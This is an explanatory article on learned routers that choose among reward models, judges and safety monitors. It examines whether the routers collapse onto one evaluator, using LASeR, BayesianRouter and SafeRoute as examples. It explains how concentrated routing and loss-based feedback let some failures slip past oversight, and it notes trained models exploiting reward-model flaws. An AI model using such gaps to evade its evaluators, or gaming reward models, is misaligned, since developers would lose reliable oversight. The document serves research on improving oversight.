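# Why Adaptive Oversight Mechanisms May Collapse onto a Single Evaluator

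## How a learned router chooses an evaluator, and what collapse means

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use other models to check responses because people cannot read millions of them. Any model or other check that scores responses, compares them or flags harmful ones is an evaluator. Some developers keep several evaluators and add a router, a learned rule that picks one of them for each item. This kind of oversight is adaptive because the choice depends on the item and, in some designs, on how earlier choices turned out. But the router may come to send nearly everything to one evaluator, and failures that only another evaluator would catch may then go unnoticed.

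Much of what researchers know about learned routers comes from two related settings. In a mixture-of-experts network, a router sends each piece of input to some of the network's parallel sub-networks, called experts. In query routing, a router selects which language model answers a user's question. Neither setting involves oversight, so applying findings from either to evaluators requires an argument that they carry over.

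### Reward models, judges and monitors

A reward model scores responses, or picks the better of two, and its output is used to train another model. The training data usually consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two responses, one labelled "better". In the cycle that *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) describes, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training program pairs higher-scoring responses with lower-scoring ones. Training then makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, and the cycle repeats with new responses from the updated model. No person has to look at the pairs. If the reward model scores a fluent solution with an arithmetic error above a clumsy correct one, training pushes the language model towards fluent solutions with errors.

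A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade other models' work, as a cheap substitute for human graders. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges by giving each one a prompt and two candidate responses, having it name the better response, and counting how often its choice matched the known label. The distinction between judges and reward models is loose, because a judge does a reward model's job when its preferences are used in training.

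Monitors screen prompts and responses while a system is in use and flag the harmful or faulty ones. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes this task as a bounded labelling decision about whether the input is harmful and whether the model complied or refused.

A judge that misses a failure distorts a measurement, and a monitor that misses one lets one bad response through. But when a reward model misses a failure, that failure becomes part of the trained model's behavior, which is one reason to care about routers used during training.

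### One evaluator, all of them, or a router

The simplest policy is to use one evaluator for everything, but evaluators have uneven strengths. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) gives an example from RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The model that ranks first overall beats the runner-up on mathematics and safety but loses to it on factual questions. Zhang and colleagues found similar unevenness when they compared the same judge models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made the judges markedly more accurate on mathematics and code. On safety and general knowledge it helped little and sometimes hurt, and it used many more tokens. A language model trained against a single reward model can also learn to exploit that model's flaws.

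Calling all N evaluators avoids the choice but takes N calls per item instead of one. More verdicts also don't always improve the result. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, added four exact copies of one judge to a panel of seven and combined the verdicts with a standard method that weights each judge by its estimated reliability. On LLMBar, a set of response comparisons that includes deliberately misleading ones, the squared error of the combined verdict rose from 0.206 to 0.286 because the repeated vote counted for too much.

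Routing is meant to combine the strengths of several evaluators while calling only one per item. When all N evaluators see an item, a specialist always has a chance to flag a problem, though the vote may override it. With routing, only the chosen evaluator produces a verdict, so if the router chooses badly, the item's record doesn't show what another evaluator would have found.

### The router's loop

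The router receives an item, which may be a prompt, a pair of responses, or a message to screen. It converts the item into a list of numbers that summarises its content, uses those numbers to estimate how useful each evaluator would be, and picks one. The system then uses the chosen evaluator's verdict, for example to label a preference pair or block a message. The router receives some feedback and updates its estimate for that evaluator before the next item arrives.

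A router that runs this whole loop learns online, during use. LASeR (Nguyen and colleagues) and BayesianRouter (Wu and Lu) both work this way, though BayesianRouter starts from estimates that a second router learned beforehand. Only the chosen evaluator returns a result, so the router gets no feedback on the others. Statisticians call this kind of repeated choice a bandit problem, by analogy with a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The router has to use some items for exploration, choosing an evaluator that currently looks worse in order to learn whether it really is.

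The feedback in such a loop rarely measures whether the evaluator was right. Wu and Lu note that nobody can get human labels in real time for the responses a model writes during training, so designers use a substitute signal. The quality of that signal limits how well an online router can choose evaluators.

Other routers are fully trained before use. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) built one to choose between two safety monitors, a small one with about one billion parameters and a large one with about eight billion. They ran both monitors on labelled examples and marked each example 1 if only the large monitor was right, and 0 otherwise. They then trained the router, a small network, to predict these marks. In use, it sends items with a high predicted mark to the large monitor and the rest to the small one.

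This design has an advantage over the online loop because its training data includes every evaluator's judgment of every item. However, it has no way to detect change. Zhang and colleagues, whose own router chooses between a reasoning and a non-reasoning judge, warn that a router trained on a static dataset may degrade badly when real queries drift away from that data. The two kinds of router could therefore, in principle, concentrate for different reasons. The online router could do so because it stopped trying the alternatives, and the router trained on fixed data because of what its training data and objective rewarded.

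### Counting the evaluators in use

The share of an evaluator is the fraction of items that the router sends to it. A router with four evaluators has four shares, which add up to one, and it is handy to compress them into a single number. The common choice is the effective number of evaluators, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the shares:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_N ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the first evaluator's share, and so on. The quantity is the number of equally used evaluators that would give the same spread of use as the actual shares. Ecologists use the same quantity to count species.

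If four evaluators have shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, the large share contributes 0.97 × 0.0305, or about 0.030, to H, and each small share contributes 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.046. The total is 0.168, so the effective number of evaluators is exp(0.168), or about 1.18. By this measure, the system uses little more than one evaluator. With four equal shares, H is ln 4 and the effective number is exactly 4.

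Researchers compute the number in different ways. *How to Loop MoE* (2026), a study of experts inside networks, uses one divided by the sum of the squared shares, which gives more weight to the largest share and would give 1.06 for the example. Confusing use per item with use overall is a bigger mistake, and *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (Veselý and Jitaru, 2026) reports the two separately. Many networks blend several experts for each input, and the per-item count measures how many experts a typical input engages. A router that picks exactly one evaluator per item always scores 1 on that count, even if it uses all its evaluators equally over a day, so only the overall shares are informative for such a router.

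### When concentration costs something

A low effective number is not necessarily a fault, and explaining when it becomes one requires three more terms. A slice is a recognisable kind of item, such as mathematics questions or one type of harmful request. A specialist is an evaluator that does better than the others on some slice, though it may be worse on average. Coverage is the fraction of failures of each kind that reach an evaluator able to catch them. Zhu and colleagues add that a router can act on a slice only if something visible before the call shows that the item belongs to it. Categories that human graders assign afterwards can therefore be used for audits but not for routing.

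Suppose a system receives 10,000 items and has four evaluators, A, B, C and D. All four are equally good on most items, but in three slices of 100 items each, only one evaluator can catch the failures: B in the first slice, C in the second and D in the third. Three routers would perform as follows.

| What the router does | Effective number of evaluators | Coverage in the three difficult slices |
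|---|---|---|
| Sends each difficult slice to its specialist and all else to A | 1.18 | 100% |
| Sends 97% of every kind of item to A and 1% to each of the others | 1.18 | 1% |
| Picks at random with equal chances | 4 | 25% |

The routers in the top two rows have identical shares, but the first is perfect and the second misses almost everything that matters. No statistic computed from shares alone can distinguish them. The definition of collapse therefore requires both that one evaluator gets nearly all items and that it gets them regardless of what the item is. The router in the top row meets only the first condition, so it is concentrated but not collapsed.

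With perfect routing, the split between two real monitors can be close to the one in that top row. Lee and colleagues calculated that, on one safety test set, a router that knew the right answers would send 5.09 per cent of items to the larger monitor, which makes an effective number of about 1.22. Its F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms, would be 0.81, against 0.67 for the small monitor alone and 0.71 for the large one alone. This is a ceiling, because no router in use has the answers in advance. Still, it means that pushing the shares towards fifty-fifty would be a mistake here.

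Full collapse does no harm if one evaluator is best on every slice. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026) makes this point about experts inside a forecasting network. If one expert has the lower error on all inputs, ordinary training drives its share of use to one, and use stays spread only when different experts win on different inputs. Zhu and colleagues found both cases among judges. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, their selection procedure kept a single judge, which was right 62.6 per cent of the time, against 61.9 per cent for all seven together. A trained combination of all seven lowered the squared error slightly but needed seven times the calls. On LLMBar, the best single judge was right 68.2 per cent of the time, while a policy that called extra judges on particular slices reached 73.3 per cent with about three and a half judges per item.

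Spreading a router's choices more widely does not by itself improve results. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026) studied an emotion-recognition network whose router used only 1.88 of its seven experts for a typical input. Giving the router and the experts richer input raised that figure to 3.25, but accuracy rose only from 66.5 to 67.8 per cent, well within the noise of six training runs. Their test could not rule out a gain of a few points, but they plausibly suggest that the experts had not learned to do different things, so it hardly mattered which ones the router used. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) consider routers that choose which model answers a query, and make a related distinction between choices that only waste money and choices that produce worse answers.

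When evaluators specialise, always using the one that is best on average can reduce accuracy in some subjects. Wu and Lu tested four reward models on 2,939 labelled pairs, leaving out pairs that all four got wrong. The best model on average was right on 87.7 per cent of pairs but on only 81.2 per cent of the mathematics pairs. Another model was more than two points worse on average but reached 90.1 per cent on mathematics, nearly nine points higher. Picking a model at random, with equal chances, gave 82.8 per cent on mathematics, only 1.6 points above the best average model, and 84.5 per cent overall, about three points below it.

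Equal use may also add little if the evaluators share blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Used equally, nine judges have an effective number of nine, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which by a standard formula from survey statistics leaves about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were right on 290 questions and all nine were wrong on 51, so routing could make a difference only on the remaining 659.

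A better statistic than the shares would measure how closely the choice of evaluator depends on the item. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) uses such a measure for experts inside networks. With equal shares, it is zero when the choice is random and largest when each item fully determines its expert. It does not show whether the items go to suitable evaluators, because a router that sent every mathematics question to the evaluator worst at mathematics would score just as well. Measuring coverage seems to require labelled failures, counted for each slice of items, and a record of which evaluators could have caught them.

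For any router of evaluators, we therefore need to determine whether it concentrates on one evaluator and, separately, whether that concentration stops some kinds of failure from reaching the evaluator that could catch them.

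## Routers that choose reward models during training

Two experiments used a learned router to choose among several reward models while a language model was in training, and their results conflict on whether the router collapses onto one. In LASeR, Nguyen and colleagues found that the reward model the router chose most often changed with the topic. Wu and Lu, who designed BayesianRouter in 2025 to improve on LASeR, report that LASeR's selection rule often settles on one reward model within a few batches. Both experiments provide direct evidence about evaluators, but they are small. Each used four reward models, none larger than about seven billion parameters.

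### LASeR's selection rule

LASeR's pool of reward models consists of Zephyr-7B-Alpha, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, Eurus-7B-KTO and OLMo-7B-Instruct. All four are chat models, and each scores a response by the log of the probability it assigns to that response. LASeR chooses one reward model for each batch of 16 prompts, because loading a different one for every prompt would waste time. Llama-3-8B, the language model being trained, writes 30 responses to each prompt, and the chosen reward model scores them.

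The router describes each batch by a vector c of 4,096 numbers, the average of the language model's internal representations of the 16 prompts. It then applies LinUCB, short for "linear upper confidence bound", which gives every reward model k a score:

score(k) = c·θ_k + α √(cᵀ A_k⁻¹ c)

The first term is the reward that the router expects from model k on this batch. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large if the router has rarely tried model k on similar batches, and the constant α sets its weight. The router picks the model with the highest score. The language model trains on that model's preferences, and the router receives a reward r between 0 and 1, which is higher when the training loss is lower. It then updates the records of the chosen model only:

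A_k ← A_k + c cᵀ,  b_k ← b_k + r c,  θ_k = A_k⁻¹ b_k

The matrix A_k starts as the identity matrix and records the kinds of batch on which the router has tried model k. The vector b_k records how well those trials went.

A simplified case shows how this rule could lead to collapse. Suppose that every batch has the same c, of length one, and that every b_k starts at zero (LASeR starts them at random values). After n trials with an average reward of r, a model's expected reward is r·n/(n+1) and its bonus is α/√(n+1). An untried model has an expected reward of zero and a bonus of α. If r is 0.5 and α is 0.3, the first model tried scores 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46 after one trial and approaches 0.5 with more trials. The untried models stay at 0.3, so the router never picks them, even if one of them would have earned 0.9. If α is 1, the first model scores 0.96 after one trial, and the router switches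 to an untried model, which scores 1. In this simple case, the first choice becomes permanent whenever α is no larger than the average reward from that choice.

Suppose instead that the vectors for mathematics batches are at right angles to those for story batches. Trying a reward model on a mathematics batch then doesn't change any model's score on stories, so the router in effect runs a separate bandit for each topic. It may still commit to a model too early on each topic, but it can choose different models for different topics.

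### What LASeR achieved, and how it spread its choices

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on three sets of reasoning questions: StrategyQA (common sense), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams). The table shows average accuracy after training.

| Source of the preferences | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| LASeR | 76.32 |
| Pairs on which the four models agree most | 75.41 |
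| Qwen alone | 75.13 |
| Zephyr alone | 74.87 |
| A random model for each batch | 74.74 |
| Average of all four models' scores | 73.65 |

Nguyen and colleagues call Zephyr the "best" single model because it ranked highest of the four on the first version of RewardBench. LASeR's lead is 1.45 points over Zephyr and 1.19 over Qwen, which turned out to be the best single model on these tasks. The lead over Zephyr is unlikely to be luck, since repeating the runs with five random seeds changed LASeR's results by less than 0.3 points. Random choice came within 0.13 points of Zephyr, but it trained for 25 rounds, compared with 10 for LASeR and the single models.

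One of LASeR's side experiments replaced LinUCB with Exp3, a bandit rule that ignores the prompt and only tracks which options have worked well so far. Exp3 averaged 76.39 on the same three tests, so looking at the prompts added nothing measurable within a dataset. This is evidence against crediting the gain to a good match between reward models and questions. Choosing the better single reward model for each dataset would average 75.16, which explains only part of the gain. Perhaps switching reward models during training itself helps, because it gives the language model less opportunity to exploit the flaws of any one of them. If so, a collapsed router would lose that benefit even if it had collapsed onto a good model.

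The evidence on how often the router chose each reward model comes from a different dataset, WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Nguyen and colleagues divided these into creative writing, analysis, coding, factual questions and mathematics. On creative requests, the router used OLMo and Eurus about 20 per cent more often than Qwen. On mathematics, it used Qwen about half the time and the other two sparingly. These choices fit the RewardBench results, which the router had no access to. On that benchmark, Qwen trails OLMo and Eurus by nearly 40 points on chat and leads them by 15 to 20 on reasoning.

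Another test also counts against collapse. Nguyen and colleagues had the router trained on WildChat pick a reward model for each query in RewardBench, and the chosen models identified the preferred response more often than any single model did. A router that had collapsed onto one model could at best have matched that model's accuracy.

The router used the reward models much less evenly on some tasks in LongBench, a test with long documents. Training on such long inputs would have taken too much computation, so the language model stayed fixed and the reward model only selected the best of several responses. On questions about documents, the router used Zephyr and Qwen about equally. On summarisation, Zephyr's share was 59 percentage points above the runner-up's, and the least used model got under 3 per cent. These figures imply that Zephyr's share was between roughly 72 and 80 per cent, and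 that the effective number of evaluators was between about 1.7 and 2.4 out of four. The router favoured Zephyr heavily on summarisation but had not collapsed onto it, because it chose differently on other tasks.

Concentrating on one reward model seems to have been the right policy for summaries. On a measure of overlap with reference summaries, LASeR scored 34.13, Zephyr alone 34.26, and random choice 31.57. On questions about a single document, where the router divided its choices, LASeR scored 37.47 and Zephyr 35.12. That advantage may not be robust, since it nearly disappeared with Mistral-7B as the language model, where the scores were 29.14 and 28.93.

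### The report of collapse

Wu and Lu write that LinUCB "often collapses to a single fixed arm after a few batches", where "arm" is the bandit term for an option. They suggest that the router commits prematurely because it has too few observations of each reward model and the contexts are too similar. The simplified case above has both features, and a router with a small α also commits prematurely there.

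The report consists of that one sentence. Wu and Lu don't give shares, the number of runs that collapsed or the dataset, and they offer the observation as a reason for replacing LinUCB with their own method. It is still the most direct published statement that a router of evaluators collapsed. It supports the claim that collapse can happen, but it isn't reliable evidence of how often.

The benchmark results don't show whether LASeR collapsed, either. If it had, the trained language model should have performed like one trained with a single reward model. On all five benchmarks, it scored within 1.25 points of the model trained with only the smallest reward model in the pool. But its scores are about as close to the average of the four single-model runs, which is what an even mixture of the reward models might produce.

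### Thompson sampling with a prior from labelled data

BayesianRouter differs from LASeR in its selection rule, the information its router receives and the router's starting point. It also chooses a reward model separately for each preference pair. A batch of 16 prompts yields 64 pairs, so the router gets 64 observations while LASeR gets one.

In the first stage, before training, Wu and Lu ran all four reward models on 50,402 labelled pairs and recorded which models got each pair right. A small language model converts the prompt and both responses into a vector h, whereas LASeR's context covers only the prompts. Whenever one reward model was right about a pair and another was wrong, the program counts this as a win for the first model. From these wins and losses, it learns a vector e_k for each reward model so that h·e_k tends to be larger for the winner. This is the Bradley–Terry method,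 which statisticians also use to rank players from game results.

In the second stage, the router holds a belief about each reward model in the form of a bell curve over possible weight vectors, with mean μ_k and covariance S_k. The mean starts at e_k, the vector from the first stage. For each new pair, the router goes through these steps:

1. It draws a random weight vector w_k from its belief about each reward model.
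2. It computes h·w_k for each and picks the reward model with the highest value.
3. The chosen model labels the pair, and the language model trains on the label.
4. The router receives a reward, again higher for a lower training loss, and updates its belief about the chosen model.

This is Thompson sampling. Draws from a wide bell curve vary a lot, so a reward model about which the router knows little will sometimes come out on top by chance, and the router then learns more about it. For a single observation with reward r, the update is:

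new S_k⁻¹ = S_k⁻¹ + h hᵀ/σ²

new μ_k = (new S_k) (S_k⁻¹ μ_k + r h/σ²)

Here σ² is the assumed noise in the rewards. The new mean is an average of the old mean and the latest evidence, weighted by how certain each is.

If the prior variance and the noise are both 1, S_k⁻¹ follows the same formula as LinUCB's A_k, so LinUCB and Thompson sampling compute the same estimates and uncertainties from the same data. They differ only in how they use the uncertainty. LinUCB adds a fixed multiple of it to each score, so the same records always lead to the same choice, while Thompson sampling chooses partly at random. If the favourite has a well-established value of 0.5 and the one alternative is untried, with an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, LinUCB with α at 0.3 would never try the alternative, whereas Thompson sampling would try it about 31 per cent of the time.

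The prior, by contrast, reduces exploration. When Wu and Lu use the vectors from labelled data, they set the prior variance to 0.02 instead of 1. If h has length one, a reward model then needs about 50 observations on similar pairs before the evidence weighs as much as the prior. Suppose the prior puts one reward model 0.5 above another. The lower one would have the higher initial draw about 36 per cent of the time with a variance of 1, but only about 0.6 per cent of the time with a variance of 0.02. BayesianRouter therefore explores less at the start than plain Thompson sampling does, and relies on a better-informed first guess. One can infer that if the labelled pairs contain no examples of some kind of failure, the prior will not favour the reward model that catches it, and the router will rarely try that model.

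### BayesianRouter's results

Wu and Lu trained a Llama 3 model with each method. The table's first three columns show how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers after this training to its answers before, and the last two show accuracy. The "best single model" is whichever did best in each column, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | MT-Bench | Chat-Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
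|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |
| Prior only, no online learning | 61.61 | 57.50 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
| Thompson sampling only, no prior | 60.99 | 53.75 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| Best single model | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
| Random choice | 58.39 | 52.50 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 |

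BayesianRouter came first on every benchmark, but the margins are small, and Wu and Lu do not report how much they vary across repeated runs. MT-Bench has only 80 prompts, each worth 1.25 points, so the lead over the best single model is two prompts. On AlpacaEval-2, which has 805 prompts, the lead is about eleven. Leading on all five benchmarks is better evidence than any one of these gaps, although the first three columns all test the same trained models.

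LASeR did worse than the best individual reward model on all five benchmarks, although it had beaten every individual model in its designers' own reasoning tests. This could be because LinUCB often settled on a mediocre model. However, the results for Thompson sampling without the prior suggest that poor exploration was not the main problem. That version replaces LinUCB, routes every pair separately and uses the responses as well as the prompts, yet it scored only 0.49 points higher than LASeR on AlpacaEval-2. Adding the prior raised the score by another 2.24 points. A fixed router with no online learning also beat Thompson sampling without the prior on every benchmark. Either collapse did little harm to LASeR's performance, or Thompson sampling alone was not much better at finding the right model. Data on how often each router chose each model would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

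Random switching also failed to help in these runs. On AlpacaEval-2 it scored 58.39, about a point below the average of the four models used individually (59.44). In LASeR's reasoning tests it had scored about a point above the corresponding average, so only one of the two experiments supports the idea that variety itself is useful.

### Why the two experiments differ

The makeup of the batches may explain much of the disagreement about collapse. On WildChat, Nguyen and colleagues filled each batch with prompts from a single category. The average over a mathematics batch should then differ clearly from the average over a creative-writing batch, so LinUCB should behave almost like a set of separate bandits. Batches that mix topics at random look much alike, because the average of 16 independent prompts has only a quarter of the spread of individual prompts. Wu and Lu mention no sorting by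 category, and they name similar contexts as a likely cause of the collapse. The link between batch makeup and collapse is an inference, since neither team compared sorted with mixed batches.

It also omits that LASeR still did well when Nguyen and colleagues shuffled their reasoning data. They don't report each model's share for those runs, so the router may have concentrated heavily without harm. However, their plot of the average reward each of the four models earned per round on GSM8K suggests that the router kept using all four. They also found that batches of one prompt gave about the same accuracy as batches of 16, so coarse batches alone probably don't explain LASeR's poor results in the later experiment.

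The amount of training also differed. LASeR went through 6,750 GSM8K questions ten times in batches of 16, which gave its router about 4,200 choices to learn from. Wu and Lu went through 7,465 questions once. If their LASeR baseline followed the same schedule, its router made only about 470 choices, divided among four reward models. Too few observations would more plausibly explain a premature commitment in their run than in LASeR's.

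Finally, the pools of reward models differed. In Wu and Lu's pool, the 3-billion-parameter GRM-Llama3.2-3B was the best single choice on four of their five benchmarks, so a router had less to gain from switching between models. In LASeR's pool, the ranking of the models changed greatly between chat and reasoning. A direct comparison would require running LinUCB on one pool with both sorted and mixed batches, and logging each reward model's share of selections for each topic.

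Neither team measured rare failures. They judged the trained language models by average accuracy or by how often a judge preferred their answers, and a fault in one response in a thousand would barely change either measure. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that LASeR does not explicitly address safety when it selects reward models. Wu and Lu also tested their router's labelling accuracy by domain, but a domain such as safety covers many kinds of failure.

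### Evidence from 2026

Work published in 2026 covers the accuracy of evaluator routing more than how often each evaluator is chosen. In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model acts as the router. It reads the query, the candidate responses and descriptions of the available reward models, then picks the reward model that looks most suitable. It doesn't learn from the outcome of each choice, so it cannot lock onto one reward model after a few unlucky trials, as a bandit can. But it depends on the descriptions, and Feng and colleagues warn that misleading ones could lead it to choose badly.

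They tested this router on about 400 items from RewardBench 2 with a pool of 50 reward models. With GPT-5.1 as the router, the chosen reward model passed 90.44 per cent of the items. The best single model passed 87.19 per cent, random choice 78.39 per cent, and perfect choice would have reached 93.47 per cent. The router closed about half the gap between the best single model and perfect choice. This is good evidence that routing can work, but it is also compatible with the router choosing one model almost every time. To gain 3.25 points on 400 items, a router needs to depart from the best single model only about 13 times, so it could have achieved the same result while giving that model 97 per cent of the items.

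Feng and colleagues also report a failure that three reward models missed but a different kind of evaluator caught. They trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of tasks with each of the three reward models alone, and each time its score on GSM8K fell from 32 per cent to zero. The trained models had begun to write every answer in the format of a different mathematics dataset, which the reward models had not penalised. With RLAR, which can also write programs that check answers, the score rose to 93.7 per cent. The failure affected every answer, though, so an ordinary benchmark was enough to reveal it.

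*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a related design from robotics, trains one reward model with four internal scoring components and a gate that blends their scores. Training includes a penalty on unequal use of the components from the start, to keep the gate from relying on just one. The components and the gate learn together, so the design is closer to a mixture-of-experts network than to a choice among finished reward models.

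Zhu and colleagues show that a rule designed to limit judge calls can concentrate evaluation on a single judge. Their method calls an extra judge only if that judge reduces the squared error on labelled examples by more than a threshold. On JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to elicit harmful responses, a threshold of 0.001 led to 3.68 judges per item and 86.9 per cent accuracy. Raising the threshold to 0.02 left a single judge for all items and lowered accuracy to 83.5 per cent. On LLMBar, the same increase cut the number of judges from 4.10 to 2.00 but raised accuracy from 73.0 to 74.4 per cent, presumably because some of the specialists had looked useful only by chance. The choice of specialist was also unstable, with a typical pairing of a data slice and a judge appearing in only five or six of ten random splits of the data.

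Two studies of judges also suggest that routers need a lot of data. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) describes a router that decides whether a set of small programs or a language model should judge an item. After training on 2,170 labelled examples, it barely beat random selection, so the researchers retrained it on 78,930. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) compares a learned router with a simple rule that accepts a verdict when all the judges agree. The router accepted 91.0 per cent of 234 verdicts and the rule 89.7 per cent, with practically the same reliability. On a separate set of 96 cases, the router's decisions matched the correct labels less often than chance would predict. Its training data had included only 18 examples of the cases it was supposed to pass on.

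## Why the router's feedback favours evaluators that agree with the model

In both LASeR and BayesianRouter, the router earns a high reward for choosing a reward model if the language model's training loss is low on the reward model's labels. But the loss only measures how well those labels fit what the language model has already learned, so it can be high even when a label is correct.

### What the loss measures

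Both routers train the language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO). When an evaluator prefers response w to response l, the DPO loss on that pair is

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is a constant that the designers choose. The margin is

margin = [log π(w) − log π_ref(w)] − [log π(l) − log π_ref(l)]

Here π(w) is the probability that the model in training assigns to w, and π_ref(w) is the probability that the reference model, an earlier copy with fixed weights, assigns to it. A positive margin means that training has moved the model towards w, relative to l, since the designers saved that copy. Because the margin measures change, a model that strongly favours w has a margin of zero if the reference model favours w just as strongly.

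Wu and Lu set β to 1. Suppose training has so far moved the model towards the first of two responses by 0.5. If the chosen evaluator also prefers the first response, the margin is +0.5 and the loss is 0.474. If it prefers the second, the margin is −0.5 and the loss is 0.974, which is higher by exactly 0.5. With β at 1, a label that contradicts the model's current leaning always gives a loss that is higher by the size of that leaning. The router therefore receives worse feedback for choosing an evaluator that disagrees with what the model has learned, even when that evaluator is right.

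Both routers then rescale the result, which can magnify the difference. BayesianRouter subtracts each pair's loss from the average loss in the batch. It then rescales the result so that the 20th percentile of past results becomes 0 and the 80th becomes 1, and sets anything below that range to 0 and anything above it to 1. With a batch average of 0.7, the results for the two labels in the example would be +0.226 and −0.274 before rescaling. If the percentiles were −0.2 and +0.2, the router would receive a reward of 1 for the agreeing label and 0 for the other, the largest possible difference.

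Nguyen and colleagues at one point describe LASeR's reward as the amount by which the loss fell, but their update formula uses the level of the loss after training on the batch. The two would favour different evaluators. DPO updates the model more strongly on labels that contradict it, and in the example a small training step would reduce the loss on the contradicting label about 2.7 times as much as on the agreeing one. Rewarding the fall would therefore favour evaluators that disagree with the model. That would also be a problem, because a reward model that labelled at random would often disagree too.

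At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every label has a loss of 0.693. BayesianRouter's first batch therefore provides no information about the reward models. The losses begin to differ only after the first labels have changed the language model, so later labels score well partly by agreeing with those first labels.

LASeR differs in that it replaces the reference model at every round of training, so the margin covers only what the model has learned in the current round. On reasoning tasks, it also adds to the loss the negative log-probability of the preferred response, averaged over its tokens. This term doesn't use a reference model, so a reward model can get a higher reward simply by preferring responses to which the language model already assigns high probability.

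### When agreement with the model is a useful signal

Nguyen and colleagues defend the loss as a measure of quality. A low loss goes with a large margin, which they take as a sign that the reward model's rankings were consistent and informative. They add that DPO usually starts from a model that has already learned from example answers and can tell good responses from bad ones to some extent.

If the model's errors and an evaluator's errors are unrelated, agreement with the model identifies the better evaluator only when the model leans towards the better response in more than half of pairs. Suppose the model does so in a fraction q of pairs, and an evaluator is right in a fraction p of them. They then agree on a fraction pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Suppose also that one evaluator is right 90 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent. If the model leans the right way on 80 per cent of pairs,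 it agrees with the better evaluator on 74 per cent and with the worse one on 62 per cent, so the router ranks them correctly. If the model leans the right way on half the pairs, it agrees with each evaluator on 50 per cent, and the router can't distinguish them. On a slice where the model leans the right way on 20 per cent of pairs, it agrees with the better evaluator on 26 per cent and with the worse one on 38 per cent. The router would then learn to prefer the worse evaluator on the slice where the model most needs correction.

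An evaluator that shares the model's mistakes agrees with it more often than the formula implies, which makes the problem worse. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the router might spuriously favour a reward model built on the same base model as the model being trained.

To support the claim about the starting model, they measured the log-probabilities that Llama-3-8B assigns to the preferred and rejected responses in RewardBench. The preferred response tended to score higher, but most differences were close to zero. However, these are raw probabilities, and the starting model's rankings cancel out in the DPO margin, so the test is more relevant to the extra term that LASeR uses for reasoning. For the DPO term, it matters more whether the labels so far have taught the model to rank similar pairs correctly.

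The argument about consistency is stronger. In the example above, an evaluator that labelled at random would have an average loss of 0.724, against 0.474 for one that always agreed with the model, so the loss penalises noise. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in a version of LASeR that chose among automatic quality metrics instead of reward models. When they added metrics that correlate poorly with human judgments, accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 0.13 points, while the accuracy of a baseline that used the metrics in turn fell by 2.15. But such a test would not detect a systematic bias, because a language model can learn a consistent preference for something like long answers about as easily as a genuine standard of quality.

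Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the worry about agreement. They gave the router a reward based on the known answers, which was high when the preferred response had the right final answer and the rejected one did not. Average accuracy over the three reasoning datasets was 73.87 per cent, compared with 76.32 for the ordinary loss and 74.95 for using the reward models in a fixed order. Since the new signal did worse than even a fixed order, it was probably very noisy. One likely reason is that it is zero whenever both responses are right or both are wrong. Still, the ordinary loss evidently did little damage on these datasets, where the starting model already answered between 66 and 80 per cent of the questions correctly.

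He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied a purer case of feedback from agreement. They trained language models without outside labels, using rewards based on the model's own confidence or on a majority vote among its answers. In theory, such training amplifies the model's initial preferences, which helps if its confidence tracks correctness and fails badly otherwise. In their experiments, every method improved performance at first and then reduced it, except on small training sets, and the timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model. A router of reward models is less prone to this collapse because the labels still come from outside the language model and only the choice of labeller depends on agreement.

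### A test against human labels

Wu and Lu tested directly whether this feedback leads a router to accurate evaluators. They took the 2,939 human-labelled pairs from RewardBench 2 that they had used to compare their four reward models and replayed them as if they were new training data. They then counted how many labels from the reward models the router chose matched the human labels.

| Method | Basis of the choice | Labels correct (%) |
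|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 84.48 |
| LASeR | Training loss, one choice per batch | 85.54 |
| Online router alone | Training loss, one choice per pair | 85.68 |
| Online router, compared with three sampled models | Loss relative to those models | 87.38 |
| Best single model | Known only in hindsight | 87.65 |
| Online router, compared with all four models | Loss relative to the whole pool | 87.72 |
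| Router trained on human labels | Earlier labelled pairs | 87.92 |
| BayesianRouter | Earlier labelled pairs, then training loss | 88.23 |

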